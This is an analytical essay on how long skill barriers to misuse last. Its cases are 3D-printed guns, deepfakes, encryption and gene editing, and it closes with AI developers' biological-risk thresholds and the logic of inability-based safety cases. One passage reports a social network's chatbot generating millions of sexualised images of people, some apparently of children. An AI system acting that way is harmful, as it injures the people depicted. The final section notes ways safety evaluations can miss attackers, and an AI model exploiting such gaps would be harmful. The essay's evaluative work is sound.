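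American lawmakers first targeted the makers and the files. California allows lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute gun-making files to unlicensed people, and in 2025 it made it an offence to help others make guns illegally, according to a bulletin from the California Department of Justice (2025). Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's ban on distributing such files violated its right to free speech. In 2026 a federal appeals court said that computer code is inherently functional, so anyone claiming free-speech protection for code must show that it expresses ideas. A federal court in Florida then used the same reasoning in a case about California's law.

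The newest laws apply to the printers. In May 2026 New York passed the first law requiring new printers to recognise and refuse gun designs. The requirement starts in 2029, or later if a study group decides that it isn't feasible yet. California's governor signed a similar bill on 26 September. An earlier draft would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology from December 2029. The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), has no fixed date. It depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, first publishing a standard. If none exists by July 2029, the state can stop checking for one. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that existing printers are exempt.

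If blocking software worked, it would partly restore the skill barrier. The California Rifle & Pistol Association objected that "technically skilled individuals" could get around it. The software would still stop a teenager who can only press "print", unless a skilled person shared a workaround, just as designers now share files. Bill Decker, whose 3D-printing trade association supports both laws, told Lieb that "it's not going to work". Stricter software would also block more harmless objects, such as pipes and wall hangers.

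### Dates and verdicts

| | Almost wholly printed, fires once | Almost wholly printed, as reliable as a factory gun | Partly printed, good enough for a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that this is out of reach | 2013 | 2017 | No clear claim |
| First demonstration by experts | May 2013 | November 2013 | Unknown |
| First easy tool | May 2013, for people with a printer | None known | 2024 at the latest |
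| First documented misuse by a non-specialist | Unknown | None known | 2024 at the latest |
| Routine misuse | Unknown | None known | Probably by 2024, in 20 US cities |
| Verdict on the skill barrier | Fell, with a lifetime of zero | Still standing after more than nine years, perhaps because of cost | No claim to score |

Only experts could make the single-shot pistol at first, but that lasted a few days at most because they published their demonstration as a file that others could print. The last column is less certain, because some of the guns in Everytown's count may be wholly printed and the 2024 dates depend on classifying Mangione's gun as partly printed.

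Schumer's claim about what people could do "now" was true of making a single crude pistol but not of running a garage gun factory. In May 2013 a person with a printer could make a pistol that fired, but almost nobody had a printer, and the pistol might explode, which made it a poor choice for a factory to produce. Almost 13 years later, the San Jose teenager's bedroom came close to what Schumer had described, so his warning would have done well as a forecast with a 15-year deadline.

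The sceptics' claim that printed guns would stay marginal has also held up only partly. Printed guns remain only about 1% of crime guns in the cities that count them, which supports Eggener and Cohen, who thought other guns were too easy to get for printed ones to catch on. Sceptics who relied on the poor quality of the Liberator were right about wholly printed guns made at home, at least on the Dutch evidence, but a partly printed gun can still kill someone.

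## Generative media: from failed attempts to mass use

Printing a gun takes a printer and ammunition as well as the file, but faking a picture, voice or video with AI takes only software, which people can copy for almost nothing. The best-known fakes are deepfakes, in which a real person appears to say or do something they never did.

The name "deepfake" comes from an anonymous Reddit user who in November 2017 began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. People had long swapped faces in photo-editing programs, but according to Knowable Magazine the result looked pasted on unless both faces had the same lighting and angle. The AI learned a celebrity's face from thousands of images and adjusted it to fit each frame. The first videos weren't quite good enough to fool a careful viewer. In January 2018 another anonymous person turned the method into a free program that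 let hobbyists make a video in about 48 hours on a home computer with a good graphics chip.

### Why Hwang expected deepfakes to stay rare

In an article for the journalism institute Poynter at the end of 2018, Tim Hwang made the most detailed claim that deepfakes needed expertise. Hwang directed an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT and had led Google's public policy work on machine learning. He wrote that a believable fake required many recordings of the target, a lot of computing power, and specialised knowledge of machine learning. He called deepfakes "far from being a technology that anyone can easily pick up and use", and expected mainly states and other well-resourced actors to use them in the near term.

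Four days earlier, in Undark, Hwang had also argued that propagandists want to spread as much disinformation as possible for as little money as possible. They could already do that by putting a false caption on a photograph, so deepfakes offered them little extra for the cost. He bet that deepfakes wouldn't play a significant part in the 2020 US elections, but he didn't claim the barrier was permanent, since he wrote that costs would probably fall.

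One of these arguments can fail without the other. If false captions work as well as Hwang thought, propagandists might ignore deepfakes even after they become easy to make. But someone who wants to imitate a manager's voice on the phone, or humiliate a classmate with a fake nude, can't use a false caption instead, so only a lack of skill would stop them.

Journalists at Poynter tried to make a deepfake and "failed miserably", according to a Poynter newsletter (2019). Just extracting the pictures for a believable fake took several days and a lot of server space, the newsletter said. This is direct evidence of a skill barrier, but it comes from only one team. The same newsletter called cloning a voice "remarkably easy" because Facebook engineers had copied Bill Gates's, but those engineers are hardly novices.

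Professionals also found the work slow. A team at MIT made *In Event of Moon Disaster*, a fake video of President Nixon announcing that astronauts were stranded on the moon. The project's *Why We Made This Deepfake* describes a "painful week" of recording with an actor, then three weeks of building a model of Nixon's voice, which took that long mainly because the original recordings were 50 years old.

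### Cheap fakes

Paris and Donovan named the easier alternative in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, published in September 2019. A cheap fake is a deceptive picture, video or recording made with ordinary software or none at all. Examples include slowing a video down, using a lookalike, and passing off footage of one event as another.

That May, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had spread widely on Facebook after somebody slowed it down to make her seem drunk. In March 2020, Donald Trump shared a clip of Joe Biden that stopped before Biden corrected a stumble, making him seem to endorse Trump's re-election. Twitter labelled the clip as manipulated, its first use of such a label, according to the University of Michigan's *‘Cheap fake’ video making the rounds today likely won’t be the last*. The policy brief *Trust Your Eyes* (2019) describes a much worse case from June 2018,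 when rioters in India killed eight people after a video that seemed to show a child being kidnapped circulated on WhatsApp. The video was actually from a Pakistani child safety campaign.

In August 2019, Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* reported that security experts thought deepfakes gave propagandists little advantage over crude fakes, which were cheaper and faster to make and took no technical expertise. Software that detects editing also couldn't expose a genuine photograph with a false caption, because the photograph hadn't been edited. Camille François, who studied disinformation at the research firm Graphika, said well-funded campaigns preferred to steal or repurpose real material. Darren Linvill, who researched Russian disinformation at Clemson University, expected deepfakes to be "less of a problem than funny memes".

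GigaLaw's *Deepfake Videos Pose Threat to 2020 Election, Security Researchers Warn* reported that other experts disagreed and that some expected a "grave threat". But Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, found that synthetic media had very little impact on that election. Perhaps the only notable incident was a disinformation campaign against Biden's son Hunter that used an invented person with an AI-generated profile picture. Hwang won his bet, and the claim that crude fakes would do more harm in the near term held up for American politics.

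Outside politics it's much less clear. Nonconsensual celebrity pornography still accounted for about 95% of deepfakes in 2020, according to Knowable Magazine. *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report by Deeptrace, which sold detection software, described the impact of deepfakes as "already being felt on a global scale". A pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub went viral in April 2018, apparently because her investigations had offended the ruling party.

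The claim can't be scored for sexual images without comparing the harm done by these videos with the harm done by cheap fakes. But Hwang and the experts in the Axios article were thinking about propaganda, while most people who made deepfakes were making pornography. A risk assessment based on what propagandists would find worthwhile would have missed the main misuse, even though it was already happening.

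### How the skill became unnecessary

Hwang himself explained well how deepfakes would become easier to make. *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), written for a NATO research centre, distinguished between training an AI model and using one. Training required specialists, a large set of recordings and as many as eight processors, each costing a few thousand dollars. But the finished model was a small piece of software that people could share online or build into an app, so a "relatively small number" of specialists could make a technique available to everyone else.

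A barrier of rare skill is unlikely to last long if any one of 100 people can remove it for everyone by turning a technique into an easy program and giving it away. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance per year of doing so. The chance that none of them has done it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after one year, and 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, after five. These numbers are invented, and real specialists influence one another.

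Hwang also thought that the need for data made private people harder to fake, because there are far more recordings of a president than of a neighbour. This was true while each new face or voice required its own training. Developers later trained general models on pictures and recordings of huge numbers of people, and these models needed only a photograph or a short recording of a new person. Adam Dodge, a lawyer who worked with abuse survivors, was more accurate when he told Knowable Magazine that ordinary people would increasingly become targets, because "unsophisticated perpetrators" no longer needed a real nude picture to threaten someone.

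Simple face swaps were available in a Chinese phone app by 2019. Convincing results took longer:

- **Images.** In 2022, companies opened services to the public that turned a written description into a realistic picture.
- **Voices.** Commercial services that could copy a voice from a short recording became widely available in early 2023.
- **Video.** By 2025, people could describe a scene in words and get a short, realistic video with speech.

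Popa, Pallath and colleagues (2025) examined the cost and capabilities of readily available tools in *Deepfake Technology Unveiled*. They concluded that the cost and skill required to make high-quality deepfakes had fallen dramatically, according to a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC.

### Why detection didn't solve the problem

In July 2020 Hwang published another report, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make but thought that detection software could keep them "largely at bay". He believed custom-made fakes from technically sophisticated actors would be the greater threat over time.

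He had explained the reasoning in the NATO paper. Detection software learns from examples, and a popular app produces many, so the easiest fakes to make should also be the easiest to detect. A state that built its own model and saved its fakes for a crucial moment would leave detection software without examples to learn from.

Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* warned against taking comfort from this argument, and detection already had weaknesses. In 2018 researchers noticed that people in deepfakes didn't blink realistically, but according to Knowable Magazine, new fakes blinked realistically within a couple of months. Social networks also compress uploaded videos, which can erase the traces that detectors look for. Even if a detector catches 90% of fakes, when people make a hundred times as many, the number that get through is ten times the original total.

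A more basic problem is that many victims suffer whether or not software can detect the fake. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her is humiliated even if they all know it's fake. In a phone scam, the money may be gone before anyone thinks to test the voice.

The forecast about sophisticated actors hasn't come true so far either. According to TrendAI's *Deepfake It ’til You Make It*, criminals no longer need custom-built underground services, because they can exploit ordinary commercial products. TrendAI sells security software, so it has an interest in making the threat sound widespread, but the finding fits the cases below. But a state's best fake might go unnoticed, and Hwang gave no date, so he could still be right.

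### Intimate images

People who couldn't make a sexual deepfake themselves could pay someone else to do it. On one online marketplace, 58 posts mentioned a price, and the average for a video was $87.50. Once the tools became easy to use, people no longer needed to hire anyone.

Children provide the clearest evidence that misuse needs no training. In 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew, and the following year a youth court gave 15 of them a year's probation. In late 2024, the American child-safety group Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About 1 in 17 said someone had made a fake nude of them, and 1 in 8 knew a victim. Given the sample size, the margin of error on the first figure is a little over one percentage point, but that figure presumably leaves out victims who don't know that a picture of them exists.

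Misuse became far more visible at the start of 2026, when users of a large social network found that its built-in chatbot would undress people in photographs, mostly women, on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that the chatbot produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

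The estimate doesn't show how many real people were victims, because it didn't separate altered photographs from pictures of invented people. It also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear. But even if only one image in a hundred showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would be 30,000 such images in less than two weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January, and the company restricted what the chatbot would do. By then the only skill a user needed was typing a sentence, so the main remaining barrier was what the company chose to block.

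### Voice fraud

Criminals were using cloned voices well before the tools became easy to use. *Trust Your Eyes* describes how criminals in 2019 used AI to imitate a senior executive on the phone and took $243,000 from a British energy company. It isn't known whether they had the skill themselves or paid someone who did.

A later case is clearer, though its purpose was political. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used a copy of Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary, which Biden still won. A political consultant had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, which the magician said took him less than 20 minutes. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million.

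It's harder to say how common voice fraud has become. A fake picture leaves a file that investigators can examine, but most people don't record their phone calls. A victim who is sure they heard their grandson may have heard a copy of his voice or a stranger crying on a bad line. Counts that rely on victims' reports could therefore be too high or too low.

### The 2026 midterms

According to Deck (2026), political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

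The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, has the best information about the ads themselves. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October the group had found 220 campaign videos that used AI at least in part, and that more than 70% of them didn't disclose it. In one video, from the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

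For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project found AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and looking for signs of AI in ads it was already tracking. The group says its count is certainly too low. The 70% figure is probably too low as well, because ads with a disclaimer are easy to find, while realistic ads without one may escape notice.

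These figures don't measure misuse, though. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, which doesn't mislead anyone about anything important. The $187 million is the cost of showing the ads, so it mostly reflects how much money campaigns had. Campaigns can also hire professionals, so their ads are weak evidence of what a non-specialist can do.

Lack of skill doesn't explain why campaigns spent so little in 2024 either. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns had held back because they worried about ethics and how their own supporters would react. He thinks Republicans moved first because their voters were more comfortable with AI. If he is right, concern for their reputation held many campaigns back for only a year or two after the technology was good enough.

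The law has had a limited effect. No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI in their ads. New York requires disclosure, but *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, that never mentions AI. In the ad, AI versions of New York's mayor and governor stroll through a park and make themselves look bad. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint in August.

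### The decisive fake that never came

For years, the most common fear was that a fake would decide an election. In 2020 Hany Farid, an expert on detecting fake photographs, described how a convincing video of a presidential candidate "doing or saying something vile" could appear on the eve of the 2020 or 2024 election, and millions of people might vote before anyone could expose it. No fake is known to have decided an American election.

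A very convincing fake video can still have little effect on an election, partly because voters have to see it in time, believe it and change their vote because of it. As an invented example, suppose a state has 5 million voters and a million of them see the video in time. If a fifth of those believe it, and 2% of the believers switch to the other candidate, 4,000 votes change hands. That moves the margin by 8,000 votes, or 0.16 percentage points, which would matter only in an extremely close race. Most people who see such a video have already made up their minds, and many of those who believe it would have voted against the candidate anyway.

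Hwang's point about cheaper methods also still applies, since a campaign that wants to make an opponent look foolish can often find a real clip. He wrote in 2018 that AI made "better puppets, but not necessarily better puppeteers", because somebody still had to invent a believable story. That limit has weakened now that AI can invent the story too.

Small effects are hard to measure, so fakes may still have changed some votes. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (October 2026), Dale Leal wrote that the electoral and social impact of the AI ads was yet to be seen. Ridout thinks the ads could influence even voters who recognise them as AI.

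In CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* (2020), experts agreed that a fake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the vote, but feared that the mere existence of deepfakes could. A politician caught on a real recording can call it a fake, and voters may stop believing anything. Ridout made the same point six years later. Calling a real video fake takes no skill, so the claim that misuse needs rare expertise offers no reassurance about this harm.

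### Dates and verdicts

Hwang's 2018 claim was mainly about "highly believable" fakes, but he also described the technology in general as hard to use. The claim can fairly be read as being about convincing fakes or about the technology in general, so the table includes crude face swaps as well as convincing fakes.

| | Crude face swap | Convincing picture | Convincing voice | Convincing video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
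| Claim that this takes special skill | 2018, on a broad reading | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 |
| First demonstration by experts | 2017 at the latest | 2018 at the latest | 2018 at the latest | 2018 at the latest |
| First easy tool | January 2018 | 2022 | Early 2023 | 2025 |
| First documented misuse by a non-specialist | Unknown | 2023 at the latest | 2024 at the latest | Unknown |
| Routine misuse | Probably by 2020 | By 2024, among young Americans | Unclear | By 2026, if undisclosed campaign ads count |
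| Verdict | Fell, with a lifetime of zero | Fell after 3 to 4 years | Fell after about 4 years | Fell after 6 to 7 years |

Hwang predicted that deepfakes would stay a specialist technique "for the near-term", but he didn't say how long that was. He was right about convincing fakes if he meant until the 2020 election, but wrong about all deepfakes if he meant ten years. Someone reading his article in 2018 would have learned that deepfakes took specialist skill, but not how long they had to prepare. Fake pictures and voices stopped requiring that skill within about four years.

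## How fast the barriers fell, and what the comparison can bear

Eleven expertise claims from the five fields are clear enough to score. The table gives their dates and the number of years between them. "First misuse" is the first documented misuse by a non-specialist, and "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Result | Claim | Expert demonstration | Easy tool | First misuse | Routine misuse | Demonstration to tool | Tool to routine misuse | Verdict, with the wait from claim to tool | What removed the barrier |
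|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photo that fools a casual viewer | 2004 | 1982 | 1996–98 | By 2005 | By 2008 | 14–16 | Up to 10–12 | Fell, 0 | Cheap home software |
| Encrypted files | 1997 | Before 1994 | Before 1994 | By 1994 | By 1996 | Unknown | Unknown | Fell, 0 | Ordinary commercial software |
| Encrypted messages | 1997 | 1991 | 2011–16 | By 2014 | By 2024 | 20–25 | Up to 8–13 | Fell, 14–19 | A default setting |
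| Simple edit in a harmless microbe | 2014 | 2012–13 | 2016–18 | None known | None known | 3–6 | None after 8–10 | Fell, 2–4 | A kit |
| Gene-edited weapon | 2016 | None in public | None known | None known | None known | – | – | Standing, almost 11 so far | – |
| Printed gun that fires once | 2013 | May 2013 | May 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | Days | Unknown | Fell, 0 | A shared file |
| Reliable, almost wholly printed gun | 2017 | November 2013 | None known | None known | None known | 13 so far | – | Standing, more than 9 so far | – |
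| Crude face swap | 2018 | By 2017 | January 2018 | Unknown | Probably by 2020 | Months or more | About 2 | Fell, 0 | A free program |
| Convincing AI picture | 2018 | By 2018 | 2022 | By 2023 | By 2024 | At least 3–4 | Up to 2 | Fell, 3–4 | An online service |
| Convincing AI voice | 2018 | By 2018 | Early 2023 | By 2024 | Unclear | At least 4 | Unclear | Fell, about 4 | An online service |
| Convincing AI video | 2018 | By 2018 | 2025 | Unknown | By 2026 | At least 6–7 | About 1 | Fell, 6–7 | An online service |

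Four of the 11 claims were already wrong when people made them, five were right for a while, and two describe barriers that still stand. Whether the first four count as failed expertise claims depends on how one reads them. Two were only implied, one fails only if its loose wording is read at its broadest, and the claim that printed guns were out of reach in 2013 was mostly about money and access rather than expertise. None of the 11 is rated "held", because nobody specified how long the claims would hold.

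### Two different waits

The time it takes for a tool to become easy to use after someone claims that misuse needs rare expertise is a poor guide to how soon routine misuse will follow. That depends on how many people want the result and how soon they find the tool. Encrypted messaging became easy to use 14 to 19 years after the claim, and wiretap figures showed routine use by suspects at most 8 to 13 years after that. Convincing video became easy to make in six or seven years, then common in undisclosed campaign ads about a year later. Beginners could make simple edits to microbes within two to four years of the claim, but there is still no known misuse, presumably because the microbes they can edit are harmless.

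Most of the delays before misuse became routine are upper limits, since misuse is recorded only once somebody counts it. The 10 to 12 years for photo editing probably reflect when a journal editor gave his estimate more than when scientists began retouching their figures. Even the upper limits are short for AI pictures and video. Anyone who waited for survey results would have responded only after the misuse was common.

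### A rate from seven barriers

Engineers who test machines often have to stop while some are still running. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), they usually estimate the average time between failures by dividing the total time on test by the number of failures. Machines that never failed still contribute their hours. The same sum, turned upside down, gives a yearly rate for skill barriers:

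rate = barriers fallen ÷ total years observed

The calculation excludes the four claims with a lifetime of zero, because they provide no years in which a barrier could have fallen. The five barriers that fell later lasted 16.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 6.5 years, using the midpoint of each range, for a total of 33.5 years. The two barriers still standing add about 11 and 9.5 years so far. Five falls in 54 years of observation is a rate of about 9% a year, or one fall every 11 years. Averaging only the barriers that fell would give a lifetime of 6.7 years, which is too short because it ignores the two still standing.

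Five events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard method, described in StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval*, gives a 95% interval of 3% to 22% a year. About three in four barriers would last ten years at the lowest rate in that range, and about one in nine at the highest.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it is valid only if the five falls were independent. AI pictures, voices and video depend on closely related technology, and the claims about all three come from the same article by Hwang. If the three count as one barrier that fell when pictures became easy to make, there are three falls in 43.5 years, or 7% a year, with an interval from 1% to 20%.

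With so few cases, a single doubtful entry can also change the rate a lot, especially when the doubt is about whether a barrier fell rather than when. The date for simple microbe edits is right only if beginners can use the kits without an experienced person beside them. If they can't, that barrier has stood for 12 years instead of falling after three, and the rate drops from 9% to 6%. Moving the date for encrypted messaging from 2011 to 2016 lowers the rate only from 9.7% to 8.8%.

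The calculation also counts a year in the 1990s the same as a year in the 2020s. The data can't show whether barriers now fall faster. Four of the five falls came in 2016 or later, but only one of the seven claims, the one about encrypted messages, existed before 2014.

### Experts do the hard part once

Except for the two standing barriers, every entry in the table's last column is something that experts made and other people reused. The security expert Bruce Schneier described this mechanism at a hackers' conference in 1998. According to *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System* (Coffee, 1998), he argued that an exotic computer attack is difficult only for the first person who carries it out. Everyone after that runs the first person's program, much as a 15-year-old can fire a pistol without knowing ballistics.

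This works so well for software because one expert's work can serve many users. Suppose an expert spends F hours making a tool, and n users each spend c hours learning it. The average effort per user is F/n + c. If the expert spends 2,000 hours and 10,000 users each spend one hour, the average is 1.2 hours. With enough users, the average depends almost entirely on c, which a default setting brings close to zero.

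Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, describes the result as a widening gap between skill and ability. His example is the "script kiddies", who broke into computers using other people's programs that they barely understood. He adds that long professional training also instils a moral code, which he thinks is why murderous doctors are so rare, and that people who only pick up the tool never get that training. He offers no figures. Medicine may instead attract people who don't want to hurt anyone, or doctors may have too much to lose. Under any of these explanations, a reusable tool reaches people whom the training would have changed or kept out.

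Experts can also sell their skill as a service. Europol's *Crime Areas* describes a "booming" trade in which specialist criminals do this, giving many more people access to crime. *Plug and Prey?*, by van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, measured what criminals could buy on anonymous online markets. The sellers covered only some of what a would-be criminal needs, so a buyer would still have to supply the rest. Sales were often modest, and the paper conservatively estimates total revenue at $15 million or more for 2011 to 2017, a little over $2 million a year. Presenting the results, van Wegberg called the trade "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed".

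### Where reuse works poorly

Physical work keeps c, the effort each reader must still put in, high. If an expert writes down a laboratory method and each reader still needs 200 hours of practice, the average effort per person can't fall below 200 hours, however many people read it. The calculation is the same as before, but sharing the expert's work no longer removes most of the effort.

A file can't contain a scarce material either. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) reviews the few serious attempts by terrorist groups to make biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo worked on them in the early 1990s and al-Qaeda from 1997 to 2001, and neither group obtained a disease-causing strain. Aum failed despite "its access to scientific expertise and ample financial resources", in the words of a US commission quoted in The Register's *US WMD report* (2008). These failures,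 often cited as evidence of a skill barrier, are also evidence of a materials barrier. It's hard to say how far either group would have got with the right strain.

Long projects are also harder to hand over, because the stages have to fit together. A person with a 90% chance of completing each stage would finish a 10-stage project 35% of the time and a 30-stage project only 4% of the time. By contrast, an app that encrypts messages does the whole job, so its user has no stages to connect.

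The rates fit this account, but the difference between them could easily be chance. For encrypted messages and the three kinds of convincing AI media, where software does nearly everything, there were four falls in 30.5 years, or 13% a year. For the two gene-editing barriers and the reliable printed gun, which involve physical work, there was one fall in 23.5 years, or 4% a year. The 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 4% to 34% for software and from 0.1% to 24% for physical work.

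Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and choosing one is often the hardest part of forecasting from the past. Here the rate differs threefold between software and physical work. Many new cases would belong partly to both classes, such as when a computer designs an object that somebody must make by hand. For those cases, scoring the design and the making separately seems better than averaging the two rates.

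### Barriers that nobody wrote about

All five fields were obvious choices because so much had changed in them. People write few articles about a skill staying rare for 40 years, so a list of well-known cases will include too many barriers that fell.

The size of this bias depends on how much more noticeable a collapse is. If a share p of all barriers fell, and a fallen barrier is k times as likely to get into the comparison as one that held, the share that appears to have fallen is kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p). Five of the seven barriers behind the rate, or 71%, fell. If k were 5, the true share would be only a third, but nobody knows k. Researchers could avoid the problem by collecting the claims before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every claim about skill from one committee's hearings over ten years.

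Those hearings would include some claims that lasted. In March 1998 a US Army colonel told a Senate subcommittee that biological terrorism requires technical competence (Franz 1998, *Army Colonel David Franz on Biological Warfare Threat*). As a claim about mass-casualty weapons, it has held up for almost 29 years, as far as the public record shows. The 2001 anthrax letters don't count against it, since they seem to have been the work of a trained specialist. Adding this claim to the other seven lowers the rate from 9% to 6%. It isn't fully separate from the claim about gene-edited weapons, but a few more like it would lower the rate much further.

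Undetected misuse makes the recorded dates of first misuse too late, but it has less effect on the rate at which barriers fell, which depends on when easy tools appeared. Those dates are easier to establish for photo editors and messaging apps, because companies advertise them. Someone with an easy way to make a weapon would have good reason to hide it, so of the two standing barriers, the one around gene-edited weapons is more likely to have fallen without anyone noticing.

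### Warnings that failed

People have also made the opposite error and warned that the need for skill, or technical difficulty, would soon stop preventing misuse. In August 1986 Douglas Feith, a US defence official, told Congress that advances in biotechnology meant "new and better biological weapons for any country willing to violate" the norm against them. He warned of "designer" weapons that countries could make with simple, quick techniques. Forty years later there is no public record of an attack with such a weapon.

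However, Feith gave no date, and he was talking about countries, not amateurs. Leitenberg notes that the Soviet Union had developed at least one drug-resistant strain by 1992. That partly supports Feith's warning about states, but it doesn't show that the work was simple, because the Soviet Union was a superpower with a weapons programme.

A commission set up by the US Congress made a forecast in December 2008 that is much easier to check. It said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The wording required only that terrorists use such a weapon, though people often remember it as a forecast of mass casualties. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commissioner Henry Sokolski said a single letter that killed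 "one or several people" could satisfy the underlying government estimate.

The forecast failed even by that low standard. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, found no biological incidents except hoaxes and a few abortive attempts to use the poison ricin. The forecast would easily come true under the FBI's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which also covers explosives. But the commission had limited itself to biological and nuclear weapons because they could kill the most people, as The Register reported at the time.

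The commission was also inconsistent about skill. In 2008 it accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary". Its follow-up report, the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), said that developing and using biological weapons was "well within their present capabilities". But the next sentence said al-Qaeda would acquire that capability if it recruited skilled bioscientists, which implies that it did not yet have it. According to the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism*, the commission also never explained how it arrived at "more likely than not" within five years.

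A single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave odds only slightly better than even, but other forecasts also missed. Leitenberg quotes Senator William Frist, who in 2005 called a biological attack within ten years "inevitable". The National Interest's *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (2012) describes a survey in which 79% of terrorism experts thought another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 was likely or certain in the United States by the end of 2011. More than three-quarters of the experts had worked in government. The survey shows that a large majority of experts can be wrong, though it wasn't about how much skill an attack requires.

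These three forecasts weren't independent, any more than the three kinds of AI media were. If they had been, and each had a 60% chance of coming true, all three would have failed only 6% of the time. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, traces how the threat of biological terrorism became "received knowledge" in Washington during the 1990s despite informed dissent, including inside the government. The warnings may have continued partly because they attracted funding. Leitenberg estimates that the US authorised $57 billion for biological defence after the 2001 letters, and suspects that people who wanted the funding to continue would keep issuing warnings. By 2014 Mauroni was complaining that such warnings no longer brought in more resources.

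The absence of attacks also doesn't prove that the need for skill prevented them. Mauroni suggests that the American campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted such plans, or that terrorist groups were never very interested in these weapons or able to use them. If few groups tried, the five years to 2013 were a poor test of how much skill an attack would have taken.

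## How AI developers' risk cases rely on scarce expertise now

AI companies now make claims about how much expertise it takes to misuse their own products. Before releasing a model, they ask whether it could substitute for a dangerous skill that a user lacks. These claims are easier to check than most older ones because the companies specify in advance what kind of attacker they are considering and how much help would be too much.

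### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk includes two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

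The CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can do the work of the rare experts whose skill is "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. According to the footnotes, the weapon would have to be capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19, and the attackers would be a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists.

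This definition includes most parts of an expertise claim. "Primary barrier" means that a particular skill is the main obstacle to causing the harm, "hundreds" means that few people have that skill, and "currently" means that this could change. The claim that skill is the main obstacle is the most doubtful, because materials or teamwork may be harder to secure. A model that helped with those could raise the risk without replacing any specialist.

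In another footnote, Anthropic compares the team's chances with those in a world where the best AI models date from 2023. A fixed baseline matters because small gains compound. If each new model made a team 1.3 times as capable as the model before, no single release would look dramatic, but after five releases the team would be about 3.7 times as capable.

OpenAI's thresholds in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework were similar. Its "High" level covered models that give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. It defined novices as people with a basic relevant technical background. A model could reach the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. This criterion covered helping experts, whereas Anthropic's covers replacing them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework described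 attackers by their resources, which it put at low to medium, rather than by their training, so it is harder to tell how much Google was relying on a lack of skill.

### How an inability argument works

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs an inability argument. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute published a template for one about cyberattacks. It works down from a general claim to test results:

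1. **Top claim.** The model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. **Risk models.** The developer describes the ways in which harm could come about, including who would attack and how.
3. **Proxy tasks.** For each risk model, the developer picks tasks that can stand in for the difficult parts of a real attack.
4. **Evaluation settings.** The developer decides what tools, time and help the model gets.
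5. **Results.** If the model does badly enough on the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it can't contribute much to any of the attacks described, and so that the top claim is true.

Developers make assumptions about attackers' skill in the middle three steps. Suppose a developer worries that an office worker with no security training will try to steal a company's records. The developer assumes the worker can write a deceptive email but can't find a flaw in the company's software, so it tests the model only on finding flaws. When the model fails, the developer declares it safe.

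That conclusion could be wrong in several ways. The worker might buy a flaw from a specialist, in which case the developer has tested the wrong step. An experienced hacker, who isn't in the risk model, might use the same AI to attack ten times as many companies. Or the worker might download instructions that get more out of the AI than the developer's testers did.

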